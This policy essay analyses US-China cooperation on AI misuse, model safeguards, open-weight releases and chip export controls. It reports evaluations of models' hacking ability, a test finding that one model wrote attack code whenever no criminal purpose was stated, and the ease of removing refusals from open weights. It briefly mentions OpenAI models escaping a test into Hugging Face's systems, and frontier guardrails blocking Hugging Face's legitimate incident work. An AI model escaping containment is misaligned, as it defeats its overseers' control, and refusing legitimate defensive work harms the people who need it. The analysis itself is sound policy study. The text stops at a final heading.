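If American companies stop their AI models from helping criminals break into hospitals' computers and demand ransoms, but Chinese companies do not, a gang can use a Chinese model to attack hospitals in either country. Each government therefore benefits when the other country's companies add safeguards, even while it hopes those companies fall behind in AI.

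This argument works only if AI gives private attackers help they could not easily get elsewhere and the results harm both countries. Attackers must also be able to switch between American and Chinese models, because otherwise one country's safeguards would be enough. The safeguards must not greatly reduce either country's commercial or military strength. Rival states have reasoned this way about crime before. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of American and Chinese agreements to fight money laundering through cryptocurrency.

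### How much AI helps attackers

The evidence is strongest for cyberattacks. In April 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had completed a simulated attack on a company network in three of ten attempts. No earlier model had completed it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. By December, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten a harder network in all 12 runs, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). That network had no deliberately planted way in. However, AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the testers had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the model some extra access at the start. An attack would be harder for a criminal using the public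 version against a company with active defenders.

Tests on real products had similar results. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular's outside evaluation of a slightly earlier OpenAI model, reports a 39 per cent success rate on hard challenges, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the most difficult challenges.

None of this shows what criminals actually do. The security specialist Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, wrote in September that attackers were clearly using AI to write better phishing messages and clone websites. But he saw no rise in attacks through previously unknown flaws, probably because old, unrepaired flaws were still profitable enough. A month later, companies and researchers disclosed so many critical flaws that people began to speak of "Black October". Nathan Lambert (2026), an advocate of open models, was worried enough to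 ask in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* whether he had misjudged the danger. But engineers can repair disclosed flaws, so the surge doesn't by itself mean that attackers are winning.

The evidence on biology is more mixed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a study from the summer of 2025 in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete a set of biology tasks. Four of the 77 people who could use leading AI models as well as the internet finished the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet, which was not a significant difference.

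The people with AI got somewhat further through the intermediate steps. When the researchers later pooled the results, they estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range from a reduction of about a quarter to a 2.6-fold increase. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also provides little evidence about trained biologists or the much stronger models of late 2026. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats that model as reaching the company's risk threshold for help with known types of chemical and biological weapons. Two months later, Anthropic judged that its newer Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons.

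The evidence that AI helps attackers is strong for hacking skill, weaker for actual crime, and uncertain for biological weapons. But an engineered epidemic could kill so many people that cheap precautions would make sense even if the chance of one were small.

### Whether both countries would lose

The two countries' shared interest is clearest in preventing the misuse of biology, because a dangerous new virus released in either country would probably reach the other. Hackers, however, can choose victims in only one country. A government may tolerate a gang of hackers that robs only foreigners, and may even buy what the gang steals.

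In March 2025 the US Justice Department charged employees of i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, along with two Chinese police officers. Prosecutors said the company sometimes hacked on the orders of China's security agencies, and sometimes hacked on its own initiative and then offered the agencies the stolen data. Beijing rejects such accusations, and in October 2025 it accused the US National Security Agency of breaking into China's national time service.

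Hackers already use AI. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the American defence contractor Booz Allen, describes an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in late 2025, in which AI did nearly all the hacking. Anthropic blamed a Chinese state-backed group that had used its Claude model. In August 2026, researchers found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). States may also be behind attacks that look like ordinary crime. The FBI blamed North Korea when hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October, The Record reported.

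Both governments therefore want to keep hacking tools that they would like to deny to others. This makes cooperation harder but does not necessarily prevent it. The nuclear powers have worked together for decades to stop others from getting the bomb while keeping their own. Washington and Beijing could leave spying out of any agreement on hacking and name only crimes that neither wants to defend, such as ransom attacks on hospitals. They tried to single out commercial theft in a similar way in 2015. Attributing attacks would still be a problem, because a government could claim that its own contractor was a criminal it had failed to catch.

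### What the two governments say

American officials have been more specific than Chinese officials. During the Beijing summit in May 2026, Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that the two countries would set up a protocol of best practices to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models. As of early December, neither government was known to have published one. Before the New York talks, Bessent said he expected them to cover both open and closed models, according to Curi and Caputo. Afterwards, he said the two sides had discussed private actors using AI for cyber or biological threats (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*).

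Xi told Trump at the White House on 24 September that the two countries could "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI". *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) quotes this from the Chinese readout, according to which Trump also supported more cooperation on AI. The readout does not define misuse, and Beijing may mean more by it than Washington does. Brown notes that China's spy chief had recently warned of AI-driven information and "cognitive" warfare against the government. An American administration could hardly help China stop its citizens from using AI to criticise the Communist Party, so the two governments would have to specify which harms any joint work covers.

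In October, Bessent told Axios that Chinese officials "didn't realize how powerful their open source models are", and described those models as nearly as good as American ones but "without guardrails". This presents the models as a problem for China too, though it is only his account of what Chinese officials think. In November, however, he cited cyberattacks with "dangerous" Chinese models as a reason for American laboratories to keep their lead, AsiaOne reported. He had said in June that America's "biggest risk" in AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). A Chinese official who hears these statements could reasonably suspect that an American request for safeguards is partly meant to slow Chinese companies down.

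### Safeguards in each country

The United States and China express similar concerns about AI risks. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 American and Chinese policy and company documents and found at least moderate agreement on every major category of risk except privacy. But the documents were collected in April 2024, before Trump cancelled Biden's main executive order on AI and before China revised its own guidance.

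In version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, China's cybersecurity standards committee warns that extremists could use AI to learn how to make nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. The committee advises developers to keep sensitive material about these weapons out of their training data. It also recognises that criminals can build malicious models from open ones. But the framework is advice, and China's binding rules have a different emphasis. Under regulations from 2023, companies must generally pass a security assessment before they offer a chatbot to the Chinese public, and the official tests concentrate on political and other unlawful content. The regulations do not clearly cover a company that only publishes a model for people abroad to download.

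The American government requires even less before release, though Bessent said in October that the government reserved the right to step in if a laboratory ignored safety concerns. But California requires large developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks, including AI assistance with biological weapons and major cyberattacks.

Most of the protection in the United States therefore comes from the companies. OpenAI has a "Critical" level for models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, so it tested its safeguards more heavily. Users reach such a model through the company's own computers, which lets the company watch for suspicious requests, block them and close accounts.

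Seventeen Chinese companies signed voluntary safety commitments in 2024, and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, also joined the international commitments that companies made in Seoul that year. Z.ai trained its GLM-5.3 model to find security flaws. In August 2026 it delayed publishing the model's weights for two weeks to strengthen safeguards, and at first gave only selected security partners access.

Tests so far suggest that Chinese models have weaker safeguards than American ones, although the results depend on how requests are worded. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), an American government evaluation, the model refused most openly malicious requests but never refused to develop attack code when the request stated no criminal purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. CAISI did not check whether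 those answers were correct. The nonprofit SaferAI found no refusals on its cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

### The dispute over open-weight models

Even good refusals would protect little once a model's weights are public, because users can remove them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, found that the best open models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025, and Epoch AI's October estimate was close to this. Using these models for attacks is also cheap. A long simulated attack cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with China's DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model did not get as far. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026)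 reported in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3, in a controlled test, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000 each.

Attackers who wait a few months can therefore switch to an open Chinese model. If Chinese companies stopped publishing weights but Amazon continued, defenders would gain at most about 12 weeks, because by Raschka's calculation the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was only that far behind the best Chinese one in general ability. A limit on open release would have to cover both countries to give defenders more time than that.

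Many people would oppose such a limit for good reasons. AISI notes that users can run open models privately, adapt them, and rely on them not to change, and that some safety research is impossible without access to the weights. Defenders also need open models, and Z.ai argues that an open world needs "an open shield". When Hugging Face investigated the breach by OpenAI's models, guardrails on American frontier models blocked its requests for help, so it used the open model GLM-5.2.

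Both sides of this dispute have a point, and the timing of a release may matter more than whether the model is open or closed. If a developer gives defenders a new model several months before everyone else, they can find and repair flaws first. Z.ai's two weeks are a step in this direction, but they add less than a tenth to a six-month lag.

### What the two countries could do together

Screening orders for synthetic DNA may be the easiest place to start. Laboratories buy DNA from specialised suppliers, which can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. A terrorist who failed an American supplier's checks could try a Chinese one, so each country benefits if the other screens. Many large suppliers already screen orders voluntarily through an international industry group. Screening works whichever AI model the customer used, and neither government would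 have to reveal anything about its models. Screening would not stop someone who obtained a pathogen in another way, and the governments would have to be careful about sharing lists of the most worrying sequences.

The two governments could also warn each other about criminal groups. If an AI company noticed a gang using its model to attack hospitals in the other country, its government could pass on the gang's network addresses. The planned incident channel might carry such messages, though Bessent has described it as a line for accidents involving a country's own models. Officials who feared that a gang worked for the other government would probably not share the warning, to avoid revealing how they had found the gang. The two governments could start with the online fraud gangs of Southeast Asia, which steal from both Chinese and American victims.

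Sharing test methods is harder. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a good test of hacking ability may contain sensitive information, and that the techniques testers use to get the best performance from a model could help a rival improve its own. A developer who wants a model to have a dangerous skill could also use a detailed test of that skill as a target. Bucknall and colleagues consider shared procedures less risky than joint testing. The two governments could agree, for example, that companies should test an open model with its refusals removed, as a criminal would use it, and decide beforehand which results would stop a release. Each country could keep its own test questions secret. This would fit Bessent's stated aim of exchanging practices for testing models before release.

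An agreement to withhold the weights of models that fail such tests would be the most valuable step, but it would also hurt Chinese companies the most. Publishing weights wins them users abroad who might not trust a service run from China, and some American politicians already treat those models as a threat in themselves. A temporary delay would hurt companies less than a ban, since they could sell supervised access in the meantime. Withholding the weights would also protect China's own hospitals and banks, which criminals can attack with Chinese models as easily as with any others.

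Beijing could still fairly object that the two sides would not be equally able to check each other's safeguards. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and tested it on its own servers, without asking anyone in China. Chinese testers cannot do the same with a closed American model, so they would have to trust American companies' accounts of their safeguards.

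## What each government wants from the talks

Criminal misuse is a small part of what either government has written about AI. Beijing has written mostly about who is allowed to have the technology and who makes the rules for it. Washington's main concern has been staying ahead, though it has also listed a smaller number of dangers it would like to discuss with China.

### Beijing's documents

Xi announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, a month before he and Biden agreed to hold talks. It is a short list of principles, many of which Chinese officials have repeated since. The initiative says that every country, whatever its size or political system, should have an equal right to develop and use AI, and that governments should not form exclusive groups or put up barriers to hold others back. It also says that developers should share the technology openly, that testing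 should depend on how risky a system is, and that AI should always remain under human control. It asks major powers to take "a prudent and responsible attitude" to military AI. China's Foreign Ministry used the same phrase after the Lima meeting a year later, so that part of the two governments' shared wording probably came from Beijing.

In July 2025 China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan, three days after the Trump administration published its own plan. Most of the Chinese plan is about development, including computing infrastructure, data and help for poorer countries. One part, on safety, proposes risk testing, sharing information about threats, and emergency response. The day the plan came out, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. The organisation was founded in Shanghai in 2026, according to Qing Yuan's essay *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (roughly, "How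 to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"), published in 2026 in the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*.

The bilateral dialogue is a small part of this programme. On 28 September 2026, two days after China confirmed the dialogue, a reporter asked whether it would be enough as a framework for governing AI worldwide. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun answered that the United Nations should be the main channel, according to Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S* (2026). He added that China was willing to keep talking to Washington through the dialogue "and other channels", which he described as part of a stable relationship between the two countries. Commentary on Yuyuan Tantian, the state broadcaster's social media account, likewise said that discussions of AI should include more countries.

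Qing Yuan's essay, published on 16 November, gives the strongest warning about AI of these texts. Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of breaking free of human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion", meaning very rapid self-improvement, AI might develop goals that people did not intend and even threaten human survival. Qing Yuan also complains that a few rich countries have 87 per cent of large models and 91 per cent of the industry's venture capital, and that "some countries" keep imposing export controls. The essay concludes that these controls have damaged trust and made it hard for the major powers to cooperate on military AI and joint risk assessment.

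### Washington's documents

*Winning the Race*, the Trump administration's plan of July 2025, presents China mainly as a competitor. The administration wanted to enforce chip controls more strictly, sell complete packages of American hardware and models to allies, and counter Chinese influence in international bodies, including the UN. It also encouraged American companies to release open-weight models, partly because it expected some of these models to become global standards.

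A smaller section of the plan covers dangers. It gives CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, the job of checking frontier models for national security risks, and calls for better screening of DNA orders and better preparation for AI incidents inside the United States. These items are the closest to what Bessent later raised with the Chinese.

The American aims are mainly to compare test methods and exchange warnings. Bessent described them most fully in his speech of 10 November. Besides the AI dialogue, the speech covered tariff cuts, farm purchases and new boards for trade and investment, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). He said the two countries had to "reconcile the demands of competition with the responsibilities of leadership", but also that they "should harbor no illusions" about their differences, as *US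 and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* reported.

Trump has been clearer about what he opposes than about what he wants. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Slashdot's *Trump Denounces Attempts to Control AI, Wants It Renamed 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). At the APEC summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management.

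Reports differ on what kind of regulation Trump opposed in his next sentence. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relies on White House press pool reports, quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation". *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı*, from the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, has "globalist regulation". The second version would match his UN speech and allow strong American rules. But in both versions he then opposed anything that would control and stifle the technology, so the difference is probably small.

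| Issue | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Risks that come first | Misuse across borders, military misjudgement, loss of control, and a widening gap between rich and poor countries | Private actors with cyber or biological weapons, accidents involving models, and losing the lead to China |
| United Nations | The main channel for governing AI | No global rules, and suspicion of Chinese influence in UN bodies |
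| Access to technology | An equal right for all countries, and an end to export controls | Sales to allies, and limits on advanced chips for China |
| Development aid | Computing power, training and simple applications for poorer countries | Exports of American systems to partners |
| Testing before release | Tests that depend on a system's risk, and a shared scale of severity | Exchange of best practices, with voluntary testing at home |
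| Open models | Open sharing as a principle | Support for American open models, and warnings about Chinese ones |
| Separating safety from trade | Difficult, because export controls damage trust | Possible in principle, though the Treasury negotiates both |

Both governments want their own companies' models to spread, which complicates their disagreement over open models. In *从技术变革到全球治理* (roughly, "From technological change to global governance"), Zhou Li (2026) presents cheap, downloadable Chinese models as a contribution to the world and a challenge to companies that charge for access to closed ones. American officials make much the same case for American models. A proposal from either side to restrict open release can therefore easily look like an attempt to win customers.

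China and the United States also use aid partly to compete for influence. The US plan offers smaller countries American products. At APEC, Xi promised $20 million for cooperation within the group and for new institutions in fields such as digital technology, data flows and clean energy, IANS reported. The sum is small by the standards of the AI industry, but it gives smaller countries a reason to support Chinese positions.

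### The same words with different meanings

Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security", and speakers rely on context to tell which is meant. English-speaking specialists usually use "safety" for preventing harm that a system causes by malfunctioning or pursuing the wrong goal, and "security" for protection against thieves, spies and enemies. Qing Yuan uses *anquan* for the dangers of runaway models, and also when accusing other countries of stretching national security to justify restrictions.

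In official use, the word also covers political stability. The national security doctrine Xi introduced in 2014 puts political security first, which in practice means protecting the Communist Party's rule. In 2024 China's cybersecurity standards committee listed 31 risks for companies to test for before offering a chatbot to the public. The first category on the list is content that violates "core socialist values", including calls to overthrow the state.

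This could cause trouble if the two countries exchanged test results. Suppose a Chinese model refuses to discuss the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. The refusal would help it pass a Chinese *anquan* test but count against it in the United States, because under Trump's plan, CAISI is supposed to check Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. Officials from both countries could agree that models should be "safe" and then mark the same answer in opposite ways. They could avoid this by agreeing to test for specific behaviours, such as writing attack code or escaping from a closed computer system.

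The US government has also changed its vocabulary. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute CAISI, dropping the word "safety". On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order applies to official communications, websites and policy documents but leaves existing laws unchanged, according to Free Press Journal's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026).

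Because the label covers AI in general, a "super intelligence incident" could involve an ordinary chatbot. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. That period ended in late November, but *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the term was still causing confusion in early December. If the administration adopted a narrow definition, the American text on the incident channel could then cover fewer events than the Chinese text, without any renegotiation.

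Xi and Trump also seem to mean different things by "control". Xi is talking about people controlling machines when he says that AI must remain under human control, while Trump seems to mean governments controlling companies when he opposes efforts to control AI. These positions are compatible, although in China the state would expect to do much of the controlling of both machines and companies.

### Whether Beijing means it

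Chinese warnings about losing control of AI could reflect real worry, but they could also be a way to pressure the United States over export controls.

The *Qiushi* essay is fairly good evidence of worry. The journal's main readers are party officials, and an author who only wanted to impress Americans would have chosen another outlet and language. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative publication, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026). On 27 November the journal's website republished part of the essay as *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (roughly, "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?"). This version keeps the warning about human survival but omits the complaint about export controls, so at least the editors thought the warning could stand without it.

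The essay also offers little advice on what to do. The warning takes up one sentence, after longer passages on faked videos, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. On cooperation, Qing Yuan recommends starting with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, disease monitoring and disaster relief. This makes some sense because rival powers are unlikely to agree on everything soon, but an official who took the threat to human survival seriously would presumably want some early work on that threat as well.

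An earlier commentary on *Qiushi*'s website supports both readings. Zhong Yan (2026) discussed the OpenAI models that had broken out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (roughly, "Who should take the blame if AI gets out of control?"), published in July. Zhong explains why a capable system could do harm without malice, cites Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance of complete loss of control, and gives Yann LeCun's opposing view. The article then blames the American preference for markets over safety and ends by opposing the misuse of "national security". Most of the article is about the technical risk, and Zhong did not need that much technical discussion to make the political argument.

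Even if the warnings are a tactic, they are not obviously meant to stop American companies from developing frontier models. The Chinese documents described here contain requests for access and shared rules, but none for a pause in development, even though a pause would help the country that is behind. The evidence suggests that Beijing both fears an accident and uses that fear to argue for more chips.

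Beijing's future behaviour would be better evidence of whether its worry is sincere than another essay would. The worry would look more sincere if Beijing required Chinese companies to pass tests for dangerous abilities before publishing model weights abroad, without asking for concessions on chips, or if it reported a Chinese accident that Washington didn't already know about. If Chinese negotiators refused to agree on reporting rules until the United States relaxed its export controls, that would suggest the worry was a tactic, or at least show that they valued chips more than warnings.

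### Whether Washington means it

It is similarly unclear why the United States is willing to talk. The administration may want to reduce dangers it takes seriously, or it may want talks mainly to preserve the American lead, ease tensions with China and have something to announce at summits.

Bessent's proposal for an incident channel is the best evidence that the concern is real. Most of the publicly known accidents of 2026 involved American models, so his own government might have to make the first embarrassing reports. But the proposal committed him to little, because the two sides had not defined which incidents to report.

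Bessent's comments during the May summit support the less generous reading. Lawder reported that Bessent said he did not think there would be talks on AI if China were ahead. Bessent also wanted to establish American best practices and values and "then roll those out to the world". A Chinese official could fairly conclude that he saw the talks as a way to spread American rules while the United States was strong enough to do so. But someone who believed those rules would prevent disasters would also want to spread them.

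The Trump administration asks little of American companies. *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (Leong, 2026) reports that technology executives signed a voluntary self-regulation framework on the day Trump renamed AI "super intelligence". Washington is in a weak position to demand binding safeguards from China while it leaves safeguards at home largely to the companies. The voluntary approach also suggests that Washington wants to reduce risk only up to roughly the point where doing so would slow American companies down.

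Washington could answer some of these doubts by sending people from CAISI to the working sessions and accepting the same testing and reporting rules it proposes for Chinese companies. It could also keep the channel open if the trade truce expired in January 2027. If American delegates only asked about Chinese models and shared nothing about their own, Beijing would have reason to see the exchange as intelligence gathering.

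### Where the agendas overlap

The two governments can warn each other about accidents without agreeing on the UN, aid or chips. Both countries' 2025 plans include emergency response, and both governments have accepted a channel in principle. They could also compare some testing methods, since Beijing wants a shared scale of severity and Washington wants to exchange best practices. The 2023 initiative calls for governments to work together to stop terrorists and organised criminals from using AI, which is close to Bessent's concern about private actors.

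Qing Yuan's essay raises another, more practical possibility, which is prompt notice of flaws in widely used open models. Yuan reports that such flaws harmed companies in dozens of countries in 2026, and that inconsistent national rules on reporting them delayed repairs. American and Chinese companies often use the same open models, so both would benefit from learning of a flaw quickly, whichever country's engineers found it.

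Both governments also dislike outside control over their AI work, though they disagree openly about the UN. Neither has publicly offered to give an outside body authority over its laboratories. Trump rejects global control. Beijing supports UN discussions about an international AI institution, but Qing Yuan defends each state's right to choose its own system and opposes imposing a single model of regulation. Both governments could therefore accept warnings, exchanges of methods and separate national rules more easily than international inspectors.

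## Chip export controls as obstacle and bargaining chip

China has complained about American export controls in most of its official talks with Washington about AI since 2023. The controls restrict sales of the chips used to train and run large models, and of the machines that make those chips.

Chips matter because training a frontier model takes an enormous number of calculations. Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report training runs of more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to the government. An Nvidia H200 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second in theory, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations would take a little over three months on 30,000 H200s and more than two and a half years on 3,000. Companies also need chips for experiments and for serving users.

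Better algorithms reduce the number of calculations needed, so a chip shortage slows a good laboratory but doesn't stop it. Raschka estimates that China trails the United States by only about three months despite four years of controls, and nobody knows how small the gap would be without them.

### How the controls work

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls. They cover advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and software, and some work by Americans that helps Chinese factories make advanced chips. Washington also applies them to many chips made abroad with American technology, so a factory in Taiwan has to follow them.

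BIS grades chips mainly by "total processing performance", which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do each second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. An H200 does about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores roughly 15,800. Nvidia's newer B200 scores about 36,000.

A company that wants to sell a controlled chip to China must apply for a licence. Under a "presumption of denial", officials normally refuse. Under "case-by-case review", they weigh each application and may attach conditions. The US government can therefore tighten or loosen the controls considerably without changing the list of controlled chips.

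### From the first rule to the H200

The Biden administration introduced the chip export controls on 7 October 2022. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, said one of their aims was to "strangle" China's AI and supercomputing industries. It also explained that the controls cover civilian companies because Beijing's policy of "military-civil fusion" is meant to give the armed forces access to the best commercial AI, so Washington could not expect to restrict the military alone.

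The first rule covered a chip only if it had both a high performance score and a very fast connection to other chips. Nvidia responded by selling China versions with slower connections. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* found that officials had also underestimated what a company could achieve by combining many weaker chips. In October 2023, BIS dropped the connection test and added a measure of performance per square millimetre. Rhodium Group's *All In* called the new package a "big bet", partly because it assumed that "diplomatic guardrails" could contain a growing cycle of retaliation. A month later, Biden and Xi agreed to hold AI talks.

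In December 2024 BIS extended the controls on chipmaking equipment and blacklisted 140 more companies and other organisations, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*. The next day, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

Under Trump, the policy has changed direction several times. Nvidia had designed the H20, which scores about 2,400, to stay below the 2023 limits. The administration stopped sales of the chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which scores more than six times as high, in return for a quarter of the revenue.

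The formal rule followed on 15 January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved chips scoring below 21,000 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review if their memory was below a set speed. Total shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. Military uses remain prohibited, but none of the conditions concerns the safety of models trained by Chinese companies.

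US officials approved the sale of about 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). The chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released the licence records behind these figures on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen (*Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026).

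### The rule against remote access

Chinese companies can also use American chips without importing them. The AI company iFlyTek, for example, rented access to Nvidia A100 chips through third parties, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*. Many people in Washington doubted that BIS had the legal power to stop such rentals. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give it that power, according to Latham & Watkins's *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*.

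On 16 November BIS announced a rule that regulates the chips going into a data centre instead of the rental of computing power. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide companies headquartered in China or certain other foreign countries with computing power that scores more than 12 million in total, or about 760 H200s. Chips totalling just under the limit would need over ten years for the training run of 10^26 operations, so the rule leaves room for ordinary business use but very little for training frontier models. BIS counts linked data centres together, but a customer might still combine several unconnected ones.

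The rule also requires licences for most sales of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where American officials see a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. It took effect on 19 November, and data centres that already provide more than the permitted amount have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

### Rare earths and unsold H200s

China's strongest reply is its control of minerals. China dominates the processing of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, electronics and weapons. Beijing restricted exports of some of them in April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, and greatly widened the restrictions that October, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The October expansion came shortly after Washington extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted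 companies. After the Busan summit, each government suspended its latest measure for a year.

China extended its suspension by two months on 9 November 2026. It threatened "countermeasures" after the remote-access rule a week later, but on 24 November it extended a separate suspension for other minerals until 27 January, The News International reported in *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026). Beijing therefore did not immediately use its strongest weapon, but by granting only short extensions it kept the option of doing so early in 2027.

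China has also bought few H200s. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that there had been "a paucity of orders" as the Chinese tried to build their own chips, AsiaOne reported. But Chinese companies seem to want the H200s. About 600,000 were being held in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large imports to the mainland, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). In the unofficial market, the price of a server with eight H200s had roughly tripled in a year, to more than 6 million yuan.

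Beijing has let in some Nvidia H200 chips. ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 in the summer, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) said the government wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while remaining focused on self-sufficiency. Officials reportedly wanted companies to use H200s for training and Chinese chips for running finished models, which gives Chinese chipmakers a protected market.

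The stockpile matters for the talks because the Chinese government appears to value the H200 less than Chinese companies do, so Washington can't expect much in return for allowing exports of a chip that Beijing is keeping out.

### How the controls get in the way

Beijing argues that Washington cannot sensibly ask for help with AI risks while trying to hold China back. The November rule makes this argument easier to make. Its stated aim, quoted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), is to "undermine the ability" of companies from China and other "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips. American officials would answer that a stronger Chinese model is a danger because the Chinese military or criminals could use it. Chinese officials are unlikely to see that as a reason to trust Washington.

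BIS announced the rule three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and it took effect on the day of the meeting. China's Foreign Ministry called it "typical economic coercion" and said it ran counter to what the two sides had agreed, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Commerce Ministry said the rule departed from the consensus between the two presidents, Global Times reported in *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Neither ministry identified an American promise that the rule had broken.

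The rule's authorship made matters worse for Beijing, because the Treasury, which was leading the AI dialogue, had also written the newest restriction on Chinese AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The credit was unusual, and it appeared while Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick were at odds over chips.

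Still, as in 2023 and 2024, the controls have not stopped the two governments from reaching agreements. China accepted the incident channel in September, although US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer had said the New York talks excluded controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, Stanciuc reported. Xi met Trump as planned in November. Chinese ministries also make such complaints routinely. The Commerce Ministry protested in similar terms in June, when Washington closed other gaps in the controls, according to Xinhua's *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply* (2026).

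Chip export controls probably do more damage to cooperation that requires a sacrifice from China, such as delaying the publication of open-weight models, than to cooperation that requires little, such as sending a warning about an escaped model.

### Whether to trade them

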